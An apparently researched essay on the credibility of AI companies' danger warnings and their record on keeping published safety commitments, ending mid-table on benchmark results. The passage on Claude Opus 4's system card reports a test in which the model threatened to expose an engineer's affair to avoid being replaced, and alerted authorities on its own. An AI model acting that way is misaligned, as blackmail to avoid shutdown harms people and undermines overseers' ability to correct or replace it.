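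In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted in June 2026 that Amodei and two other people behind the GPT-2 announcement had moved to Anthropic, and accused them of repeating one routine for seven years: "scare, hype, release". He had been kinder in April, when he credited Anthropic with "some admirable restraint" in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, though he suspected that the company overstated the danger. He knew about GPT-2 both times, so the public release of Fable 5 probably hardened his view more than the old episode did.

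Others used GPT-2 to argue that Anthropic deserved more belief. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* contrasted GPT-2, which wrote "passable text at best", with Mythos, which found real flaws in software people had reviewed for decades. In one online discussion of Mythos, however, a sceptic cited GPT-2 as a reason to want much stronger evidence. A disputed warning could plausibly weaken later ones in this way, since a higher standard of proof slows people down even when a warning is true. But the sceptic also mentioned Anthropic's commercial incentive, and might have been just as doubtful if GPT-2 had never existed.

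The phrase "too dangerous to release" is still in use. It appeared in the headline of Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026), which relayed an Axios report in November 2026. The report, based on more than two dozen sources, said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Nobody has measured whether readers took this report less seriously because of GPT-2 or Mythos.

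### A limited stock of goodwill

After the Mythos announcement, a contributor to the forum LessWrong argued that people who worry about AI have a limited supply of "don't-be-annoying capital", meaning the public's sympathy for their concerns. This is close to goodwill, an audience's readiness to take a statement seriously before seeing proof. In this account, the supply grows when AI visibly goes wrong and shrinks when somebody makes a claim that people don't want to believe. It shrinks faster if the claim seems self-serving or has little evidence behind it. The contributor later suggested "warning fatigue" as a better name.

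The writer believed that Mythos was dangerous and that Anthropic had mostly behaved responsibly, so the complaint was about presentation. The system card's assessment of Mythos's cybersecurity skills took up about six of more than 200 pages and compared Mythos only with Anthropic's other models. Anthropic could have tested competitors' models too, been more open about its conflict of interest, and put independent evaluators' findings first. The writer noticed that even cynical commentators treated the UK AI Security Institute's results with more respect than Anthropic's.

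If the argument is right, a company that issues a disputed warning gets the publicity, while academics, governments and rival companies all find it harder to be believed afterwards. Companies would then have too little reason to be careful about how they warn people, even if all of them were sincere, because each would suffer only part of the damage.

Some commenters replied that people believe what they want to believe, so better evidence would have changed few minds. Some research supports this. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain how various events would affect their trust in those who manage genetically modified food. People who already had clear views for or against the food interpreted the events to fit those views. But prior beliefs can't fully explain the reaction to Mythos if cynics believed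 a government institute more than the company, because both were describing the same model.

Another commenter objected to the idea that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, arguing that in product safety, companies should report a problem while the evidence is still weak. This is a good reason for Anthropic to have acted early, but it could have done so without a publicity campaign. A different commenter pointed out that Anthropic could have formed its partnerships quietly and let the institute publish its evaluation as it would for any other model. Secrecy would also have been risky, because a draft announcement had already leaked and people might have reacted even worse to learning about the model that way.

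The commenter who defended early reporting also thought Anthropic's main audience was security professionals, governments and perhaps investors, rather than the general public. That seems right for repairing software, because the maintainers of Firefox could judge the reports for themselves. It is less convincing for regulation, because politicians pay attention to what voters believe.

### What false alarms do to other warnings

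Weather forecasters have worried for decades about losing the public's attention. Tornado warnings are well suited to research because forecasters issue many of them and everyone soon learns whether a tornado came. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas of the country using records of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. It calculated each area's false-alarm ratio, the share of its warnings that no tornado followed, and controlled for other influences on how many people a tornado kills. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The obvious explanation is that fewer people took shelter. A strength of the study is that it measured casualties instead of asking people what they would do,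 but it could not observe anyone ignoring a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways the records don't capture.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether its residents said they took protective action. Residents also thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the real figure. Oddly, people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they took shelter.

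Part of the disagreement may come from asking people about their own behaviour, since they may claim to be more careful than they are. But other surveys have found an effect. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) matched survey answers with weather records. People tended to see the warning system as less accurate where it had made more errors. Those who saw it as inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would respond to a future warning. The errors included tornadoes that came without warning, so a forecaster can't protect public trust simply by warning less often.

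Hurricanes are a more demanding test, because evacuating takes far more effort than sheltering for half an hour. In 1996, coastal residents of South Carolina faced evacuation orders for two hurricanes that both came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found that the first false alarm had little influence on whether residents left for the second storm.

Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer program. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a freeze cost much more. Volunteers whose program gave many false alarms followed its advice less often and made worse decisions. Small reductions in the number of false alarms made no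 significant difference. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, volunteers followed the advice more often and made better decisions. An AI company could also include a probability in its warning. This would make a false alarm easier to forgive, because a company that warns of a one-in-five chance of serious harm is not necessarily wrong if nothing happens.

False alarms probably reduce people's response to warnings somewhat, but they don't eliminate it. Many Americans still take shelter when warned of a tornado, even though most tornado warnings are false alarms. This doesn't suggest that a few bad announcements could exhaust the public's sympathy.

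But AI companies may lose more trust from a false alarm than forecasters do. An AI company may profit from a warning that makes its models seem powerful, whereas the National Weather Service doesn't profit from tornado warnings. People can also learn how reliable tornado warnings are, because they hear many and soon find out whether each was right. Warnings about AI are rare, and people may never find out whether a particular one was justified.

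No published study appears to have measured whether a disputed warning from an AI company makes people respond less to the next one. The polls fit the idea poorly, since fear of losing control of AI held steady through a year of contested warnings, but they did not measure whether people believed the companies. To test the idea directly, researchers could tell some participants that an earlier warning had proved false, others that it had proved true, and a third group nothing. Everyone would then read the same new warning and say what precautions they would support. If half of each group were told the new warning came from a different company, the researchers could also learn whether one company's false alarm makes people respond less to its competitors' warnings.

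### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The LessWrong argument depends on goodwill being easier to lose than to build. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (Slovic, 1993) provided the best-known evidence for this asymmetry. Slovic gave 103 college students 45 imaginary news events about a nuclear power plant in their community. The students said whether each event would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, then rated the strength of the effect from 1 to 7.

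Bad news affected trust much more than good news did. Many students rated the effect of officials covering up a safety problem as very strong, but few said the same of a year without reported problems. Slovic suggested that this happens because bad events are more noticeable. An accident happens on a particular day, while safe operation is spread over many uneventful ones. He also thought distrust sustains itself, because people who distrust an institution avoid the contact with it that might change their minds.

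The only event on the list that strongly raised trust was giving a board of local citizens and environmentalists legal authority to shut down the plant if they thought it unsafe. The managers gained this trust by giving outsiders power over them, and no announcement of their own could have gained it.

The students were predicting their reactions to invented events, which people don't always do well. Poortinga and Pidgeon also found that negative events had more influence, but concluded that much of this came from existing opposition to genetically modified food, since critics gave more weight to bad news. Bad news still had the greater effect among people with no strong view, though. Many Americans say they don't know enough about AI's developers to judge them, so the asymmetry may matter most for people who are still undecided.

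### Warnings that look false because they worked

One reply to the LessWrong post predicted that Mythos would have a "Y2K effect". In the 1990s, programmers realised that much software stored only the last two digits of each year and might treat 2000 as 1900. By a common estimate, companies and governments worldwide spent between $300 billion and $600 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there had never been much danger.

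Sceptics have a reasonable case. Quiggin (2005) pointed out in *The Y2K Scare* that countries and small organisations that had done little to prepare also avoided serious trouble. Defenders reply that some of those countries depended less on computers, and that many received repaired software from foreign suppliers. The bug could do harm where people missed it. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 women received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. That case does not show that every repair was worth its price.

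Mythos already poses the same difficulty. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, so nobody can use them to attack an up-to-date copy. If no such attacks occur, a sceptic can say the flaws were harmless, and Anthropic can say the fixes worked.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people initially think a company is equally likely to be careful or to exaggerate. A careful company's warnings are right 30% of the time, and an exaggerator's are right 5% of the time. After three false alarms in a row, people should think there is a 29% chance that the company is careful. But if repairs prevent two-thirds of the real dangers from becoming visible, most true warnings will look like false alarms. Three apparent false alarms are then much weaker evidence and should lower the probability only to 43%. People who forget about the repairs will judge a careful company too harshly.

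Companies can also abuse this defence, because anyone whose prediction fails can claim that their precautions worked. The defence is weak for GPT-2, which had no flaw to repair. The full model became freely available within the year, yet OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given researchers time to work on detecting artificial text, but it can't explain why little harm followed the full release.

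Outsiders can sometimes recover the missing evidence by looking where nobody made repairs, as Quiggin did. For software, they could check whether attackers exploit the same flaws in copies that users never updated. A company that wants credit for preventing harm should also keep a record of the flaws and publish it once they are fixed. Anthropic took a step towards this when it published hashes of its reports on unpatched flaws.

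### The penalty for openness

A company can also lose goodwill by reporting its tests honestly. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card that described an experiment in a made-up company. The model had access to the company's emails, which revealed that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. When testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, it often threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer kept it running. In another test, it alerted the authorities to unethical use.

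Newspapers reported that the model would scheme and blackmail. Testers had designed the situation to leave the model a choice between blackmail and shutdown, a detail headlines rarely have room for. Some people on social media said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. In Fortune, Sharon Goldman praised the disclosure but worried that the backlash would make other companies less forthcoming.

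Goldman's examples of secrecy came before the reaction to Opus 4, so they don't show that a backlash caused it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card only weeks later, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April. Anthropic itself kept disclosing embarrassing results, including the misbehaviour that led it to raise its risk estimate in September 2026. But the incentive Goldman described is real. A company that doesn't test for blackmail won't have any to report, and its model may look safer to people who don't ask what it tested.

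Recent experiments show that telling people about risks can lower their trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly divided 500 people into five groups. One group saw only a generic disclaimer, while the other four read cards describing the risks of language models. Everyone then viewed sample chatbot conversations about health. Trust in language models for health information was 0.45 standard deviations lower among people who had read the cards. If trust follows a bell curve, the average card reader was less trusting than about two-thirds of the people who saw only the disclaimer.

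This may have been an improvement. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, trust was highest in those who understood language models least, and the cards narrowed that gap. But the cards did not make people more confident overall about when to rely on a chatbot; only those who already knew more about AI gained confidence. The warnings came from researchers and were about a type of product rather than one company's model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to trust in a company that discloses its own model's faults.

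Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, came closer to that question by studying people and organisations that admitted to using AI in their work. In 13 experiments, those who disclosed it were trusted less than those who kept quiet. But in the last experiment, trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. If a company loses three times as much trust through exposure as through confession, for example, confessing preserves more trust on average only when the chance of exposure is above one in three. By this reasoning, more outside testing would make companies more willing to report their own problems.

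### When an apology helps

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, studied how people can recover trust after an accusation. Participants watched a recorded job interview with an accountant who had been involved in filing an incorrect tax return for a client. In some versions she was accused of not knowing the tax rules, and in others of breaking them on purpose to please the client. She then either apologised or denied responsibility.

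The apology worked better when the accusation was about competence, and the denial worked better when it was about integrity. People accept that a competent person can make a mistake and learn from it. But they see a single dishonest act as a sign of what someone is really like, so admitting to it confirms their suspicion. If evidence of guilt came out later, apologising worked better in integrity cases too.

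Taking back a warning is therefore awkward for an AI company, because its audience may disagree about what it did wrong. If Anthropic announced that it had overestimated the danger of Mythos, people who thought it had made an honest mistake might respect it more for saying so, but those who thought the warning was marketing would take the announcement as an admission of guilt. A denial might satisfy the second group for a while, but it would be a poor choice for a company whose internal documents could later come out in court.

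Good behaviour after a breach of trust can repair more of the damage than an apology, unless the breach involved deception. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and Lies*, had volunteers play a repeated game in which they could pass money to a partner who might keep it. Volunteers whose partner had treated them badly came to trust the partner again after a run of fair behaviour, and sooner if the partner had promised to change. When the partner had also lied to them, their trust never fully recovered, even with a promise, an apology and the same run of fair behaviour. Laboratory games last less than an hour and involve small sums, so they can't show how many years of good conduct a company would need to regain trust. But the results suggest that exaggerating a danger on purpose damages trust much more than being wrong about it.

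OpenAI handled the aftermath of GPT-2 fairly well by these standards. It reported what it had learned in May, August and November, admitted it had found no strong evidence of misuse, and released the whole model. But far fewer people seem to have noticed those reports than the original headlines, and journalists were still attributing the headline to OpenAI in 2026.

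## Have AI developers kept their safety promises?

In laboratory games, people whose partner had disappointed them came to trust that partner again after a run of fair behaviour. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is a record of kept promises. Outsiders can often check whether a company published a report it had promised, even if they cannot tell how dangerous a model is.

A company breaks a promise when the time to act arrives and it doesn't do what it said, though critics tend to call every disappointment a broken promise. If the company announces beforehand that it has changed its mind, it has revised the promise, and people can at least plan around the new one. Some promises are so vague that no conduct would clearly breach them. Companies can also rewrite a promise without telling anyone, which is hard to notice without comparing the documents line by line.

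### What companies could show for their White House promises

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models before release, publish reports on what the models could and couldn't do, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run a model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on how well they had kept these commitments.

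The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage in the original text. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a 1 if material the company had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise. They ignored leaks and press reports. The two scorers agreed on 76% of the combinations and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

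The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17% for this commitment, while its results section gives 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which has a score of zero in one place and full marks in the other. Either figure would be the lowest average for any of the eight commitments.

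A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent security that never described it scored the same as a company with none. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, but at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have said something without helping thieves.

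Some scores were also too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, which means marking sound or images as AI-generated, but many of them made no models that produce either. The study also couldn't show what companies would have done without the promises. The 53% average therefore roughly measures how much evidence of compliance the average company had chosen to publish, not the share of promises that companies kept.

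Companies' assessments of themselves were sometimes more favorable than the evidence supported. Meta, for example, said that publishing material about its models met its commitment to share information with other companies and governments. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for that because they thought the commitment required sharing information beyond what was already public. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken on each. Such a page makes it much easier to check whether the company has kept its commitments, though it doesn't prove that it has.

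### How much the safety frameworks promise

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, six of these companies still hadn't published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. This is a clear case of a broken promise, because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

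Twelve companies did publish frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies and reduces risks, decides which are acceptable, and organises its decision-making. A framework could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment on each criterion.

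Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

The standard was demanding, though, because it drew on methods that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. Many of the scores required judgement. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company has since replaced. Above all, they graded what companies had written, not what they did, so a company could earn high marks for a promise it ignored.

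The study is more useful for showing how few of the promises are specific enough for anyone to tell whether a company has broken them. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining, in terms that outsiders could verify, how much risk they would accept. Most hedged on whether they would pause development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Google DeepMind once wrote that its safety case, a structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable, "will be updated" through further testing. Its next version says that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Never updating a safety case would have broken the old commitment but not the new one, which shows how a company can have a perfect record if its framework is vague enough.

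### How a promise can change without notice

A silent revision is a material change to a safety framework that the developer does not identify in its own account of the revision. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how common these changes are. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each developer had published to explain its revisions. Seven of the developers had issued at least two numbered or dated versions, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions in four steps.

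1. Find every commitment in the older version, meaning any statement of what the company does, will do or may do. Look for its counterpart in the newer version, then look for commitments that are new. This produced 710 entries.
2. Label each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated to another document or a list of recommendations, or added. A commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened.
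3. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a test result. A change from "will" to "may" is material, but a change of wording with the same force isn't.
4. Read the company's account and ask whether a person who had read nothing else would know that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account mentions the commitment or its general subject but not what happened to it, the change is partially announced. Otherwise it is silent.

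For any revision, let *M* be the number of material changes, *P* the number that are partially announced and *S* the number that are silent. The silent revision rate then has two forms:

- strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- lenient rate = *S* / *M*

In September 2025, Google DeepMind revised its safety framework and changed a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old threshold applied to a model that "can or has been used" for this, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new wording is "has been used" and "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Outsiders no longer have a number to test against or a period to compare with. The new text may also exclude a model that could speed up research but hasn't done so yet.

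Zhu labelled this change as weakened. DeepMind could object that "2x" was only an example, but the years 2020 to 2024 weren't, and removing them also changed the threshold. DeepMind's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions but didn't tell readers that it had removed the number. The change is therefore partially announced, and counts as silent only under the strict rate. Of the revision's 32 material changes, 8 were announced, 11 partially announced and 13 silent. Its strict rate is (13 + 11) / 32, or 75%, and its lenient rate is 13 / 32, or 41%.

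The table gives the results for the eight revisions that came with some account of what had changed.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
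| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no explanation for any of them. Zhu left them out of the rates because there was no explanation to compare with the text. They contained 88 material changes, and counting all of those as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

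In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. On outside testing, the next version contains only a clause that lets OpenAI decide whether to bring in outside evaluators. None of the twelve items in its list of changes mentions this difference.

### Did the promises get weaker?

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, and 75% of them weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Including the 173 new commitments lowers the share to 48%. Because companies also added so many commitments, the 75% figure doesn't mean that the frameworks as a whole became weaker. The counts also don't show whether the new commitments were worth as much as the old ones.

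Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Under the strict definition, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient definition the gap nearly disappears, at 33% and 30%. So companies mentioned the subject of a change about equally often in both cases, but were less likely to give its direction when the commitment became weaker. Microsoft, for instance, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve. In its list of changes, it described this as "adjusting the update cadence".

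The gap between 70% and 52% could be partly due to chance. It is based on only 54 strengthenings, and Zhu's statistical test treats every change as independent, although many come from the same revision and the same announcement. But the gap was in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. The gap doesn't show that anyone meant to hide anything, since the staff who write a summary may describe the improvements they worked on.

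The coding is the study's main weakness. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. Three further runs of the same model differed from the results on 249 entries, which Zhu examined again. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. No other human coded any entries independently, and Zhu also wrote the rules and settled the disagreements. Claude coded documents from both Anthropic and its competitors, which is another reason to want a human check.

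When the two other models classified changes as announced, partially announced or silent, their agreement with Zhu was 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. Zhu's re-examination also lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. It is reasonable to rely on the finding that companies left most changes at least partly unexplained, but much less on the exact share they never mentioned.

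The result also depends on what counts as one change. When Zhu counted whole sections of the frameworks instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%. No comparable figure exists for other industries, so nobody can say whether AI companies are unusually bad at this.

### What good disclosure looks like

Anthropic published redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every edit, for five of its revisions. No other developer in Zhu's collection published any. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while the written summaries left two of them unexplained under the strict definition. A redline doesn't mark which edits matter, so readers have to work that out themselves.

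Anthropic didn't publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0. It published an explanation of about 14,000 words, but 67% of the material changes were still silent under the strict definition. Even a long explanation is a poor substitute for a list of changes. Rules in California and the European Union require developers to explain revisions but not to list each change.

A company can be open about weakening a commitment, as Meta was when it listed the change in its measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta had been less open in early 2025, when it replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a different text under the same version number. The old text covered models that would match or exceed the most capable ones. The replacement dropped "match or", so models that only equalled them were no longer covered.

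### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the policy defined capability levels and the protections each one required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind.

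In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy. Under the new version, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It can end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic (2026) said the new version drew on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. It said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that were difficult but achievable, and that some risks needed action by the whole industry. It also said it was making the change before its models reached the higher levels. If that is right, the condition for a pause had not arisen, and Anthropic revised its promise openly instead of breaking it. But Anthropic itself decides when its models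 reach a level.

In the earlier policy, version 2.2, Anthropic had already said that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, although it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. It has also long said that managing these risks should be "iterative". Even so, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because of competitive pressure. Such a promise matters most when competitors are pushing ahead, because the company is then most tempted to continue.

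The change was also less sudden than the news coverage suggested. In the first version, Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling" or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Zhu found that version 2.0, published in October 2024, replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". The chief executive and one other officer could approve temporary measures if these gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic didn't mention this change in its account of the revision. It kept a narrower promise to pause training when a model needed stronger security than the company had, but openly dropped that too in version 3.0, in 2026.

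Version 3.0 included unannounced changes as well as the announced one. Anthropic removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document, and its announcement didn't connect the two. Anthropic has since removed three earlier versions of that document from its website. The current version lists what changed, but readers can't compare the list with the old texts.

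In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model was about to require, so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Although a public redline showed the change, relaxing a rule just before it applies gives people reason to wonder whether the company would have met the original.

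### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would move the team's work into broader research.

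A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* that the team had never received what it was promised, citing sources familiar with its work. Quartz's summary of his report said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its budget never came close to 20%. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

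OpenAI didn't immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. Tech Brew also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he didn't feel in tune with much of traditional AI safety, but that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". In those remarks, he didn't say how much computing power the team received.

If the reports are accurate, OpenAI abandoned the promise in practice long before the four-year deadline of July 2027. An even schedule would have given the team about 5% each year, several times the reported figure, and OpenAI closed the team after ten months. OpenAI could make the narrow defence that the pledge set no yearly schedule, so it could in principle have delivered most of the computing power late. It could also count safety research by other teams.

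The main uncertainty is the evidence, because the figures come from unnamed sources, some of whom may have left the company unhappy. Two news organisations reported a large shortfall, which makes a mistake less likely, although they may have spoken to some of the same people. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much computing power it gave the team and how much it has spent on similar work since. A promise about a company's internal budget is of little use to outsiders unless the company also promises to report the spending.

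None of this affected OpenAI's top score on the White House commitments, because OpenAI had made the computing promise separately and Wang and colleagues did not use press reports.

### Late and missing system cards

In 2025, three developers released important models without the safety documents people had come to expect. Google defended its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying it had considered the early release experimental. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it didn't need its own system card.

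Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on how one reads its White House commitments. The version OpenAI signed in July 2023 covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover a stronger model released in 2025. If it means the day of a model's release, they exclude any model that isn't the most powerful available. The text supports either reading, so it is too vague to show whether OpenAI broke its promise.

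Google's defence that the release was experimental is less convincing, because it released Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model. People could already use the model, so whatever risks the model card described were already present, and the experimental label didn't reduce them. Google did publish the card, though, so its failure was publishing it late.

The third case is worse. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results. A draft of that framework had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, published in August, omitted those limits. xAI was entitled to change a draft, but it didn't explain the change, so outsiders can't tell whether it dropped the limits because it thought they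 were badly chosen or just because they were inconvenient.

xAI also weakened a commitment to outside testing in the final version of its framework. In the draft, it said that external testers would try to defeat the model's safeguards. In the final version, it says only that it "may" give external testers or government agencies unredacted versions of what it publishes.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

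The hardest case to judge is a promise that Anthropic may never have made. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from talking to Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen described a similar impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would build models at or near the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, to avoid pushing competitors to move faster.

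Anthropic's early conduct fit that description. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but didn't release it until 2023. By then, it said, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as more capable than its competitors' models. It has released many frontier models since.

Some Anthropic employees have replied that the company was generally trying to do this at the time but never explicitly committed to it. Anthropic's public statements are consistent with that. In 2023 it wrote that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", which commits it to very little.

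No published text shows that Anthropic broke a promise here. Amodei's listeners may have taken a description of current plans as a guarantee. He may also have let them believe in a firmer commitment than he intended to make. Or he may have made a firm commitment and later changed his mind. Two people with different interests reported much the same understanding, which makes it less likely that one of them misheard. If the plan changed, Anthropic should have told the people who had relied on it, whether or not it had called the plan a promise.

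Private assurances can help a company attract money and staff, but the public cannot hold the company to them. Outsiders can see when a company changes a promise in a published framework, so even a weak published promise is in one respect better than a strong one made in private conversation.

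## Why do researchers and security practitioners doubt developers' claims?

Researchers and security practitioners can test some of what AI companies say. When Daniel Stenberg's team received five reports of vulnerabilities in curl, they could check them against the code. Most people polled about AI companies can't make that kind of check. Practitioners' distrust is therefore usually narrower than the public's. They may reject one score, or one statement about safeguards, and still think highly of the model.

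Researchers and security practitioners also have more to lose if they trust a company wrongly. Many let AI models read their source code or unpublished research, and an undisclosed change in a model can spoil their work. They remember past corrections, too. A researcher who repeated a company's figure to colleagues and then had to explain that it wasn't comparable will probably check the footnotes before repeating another.

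### One model, two scores

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described it as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of abstract puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

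ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published its own results the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model two top scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can see, remember and do. The standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record of a game when it gets too long.

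| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
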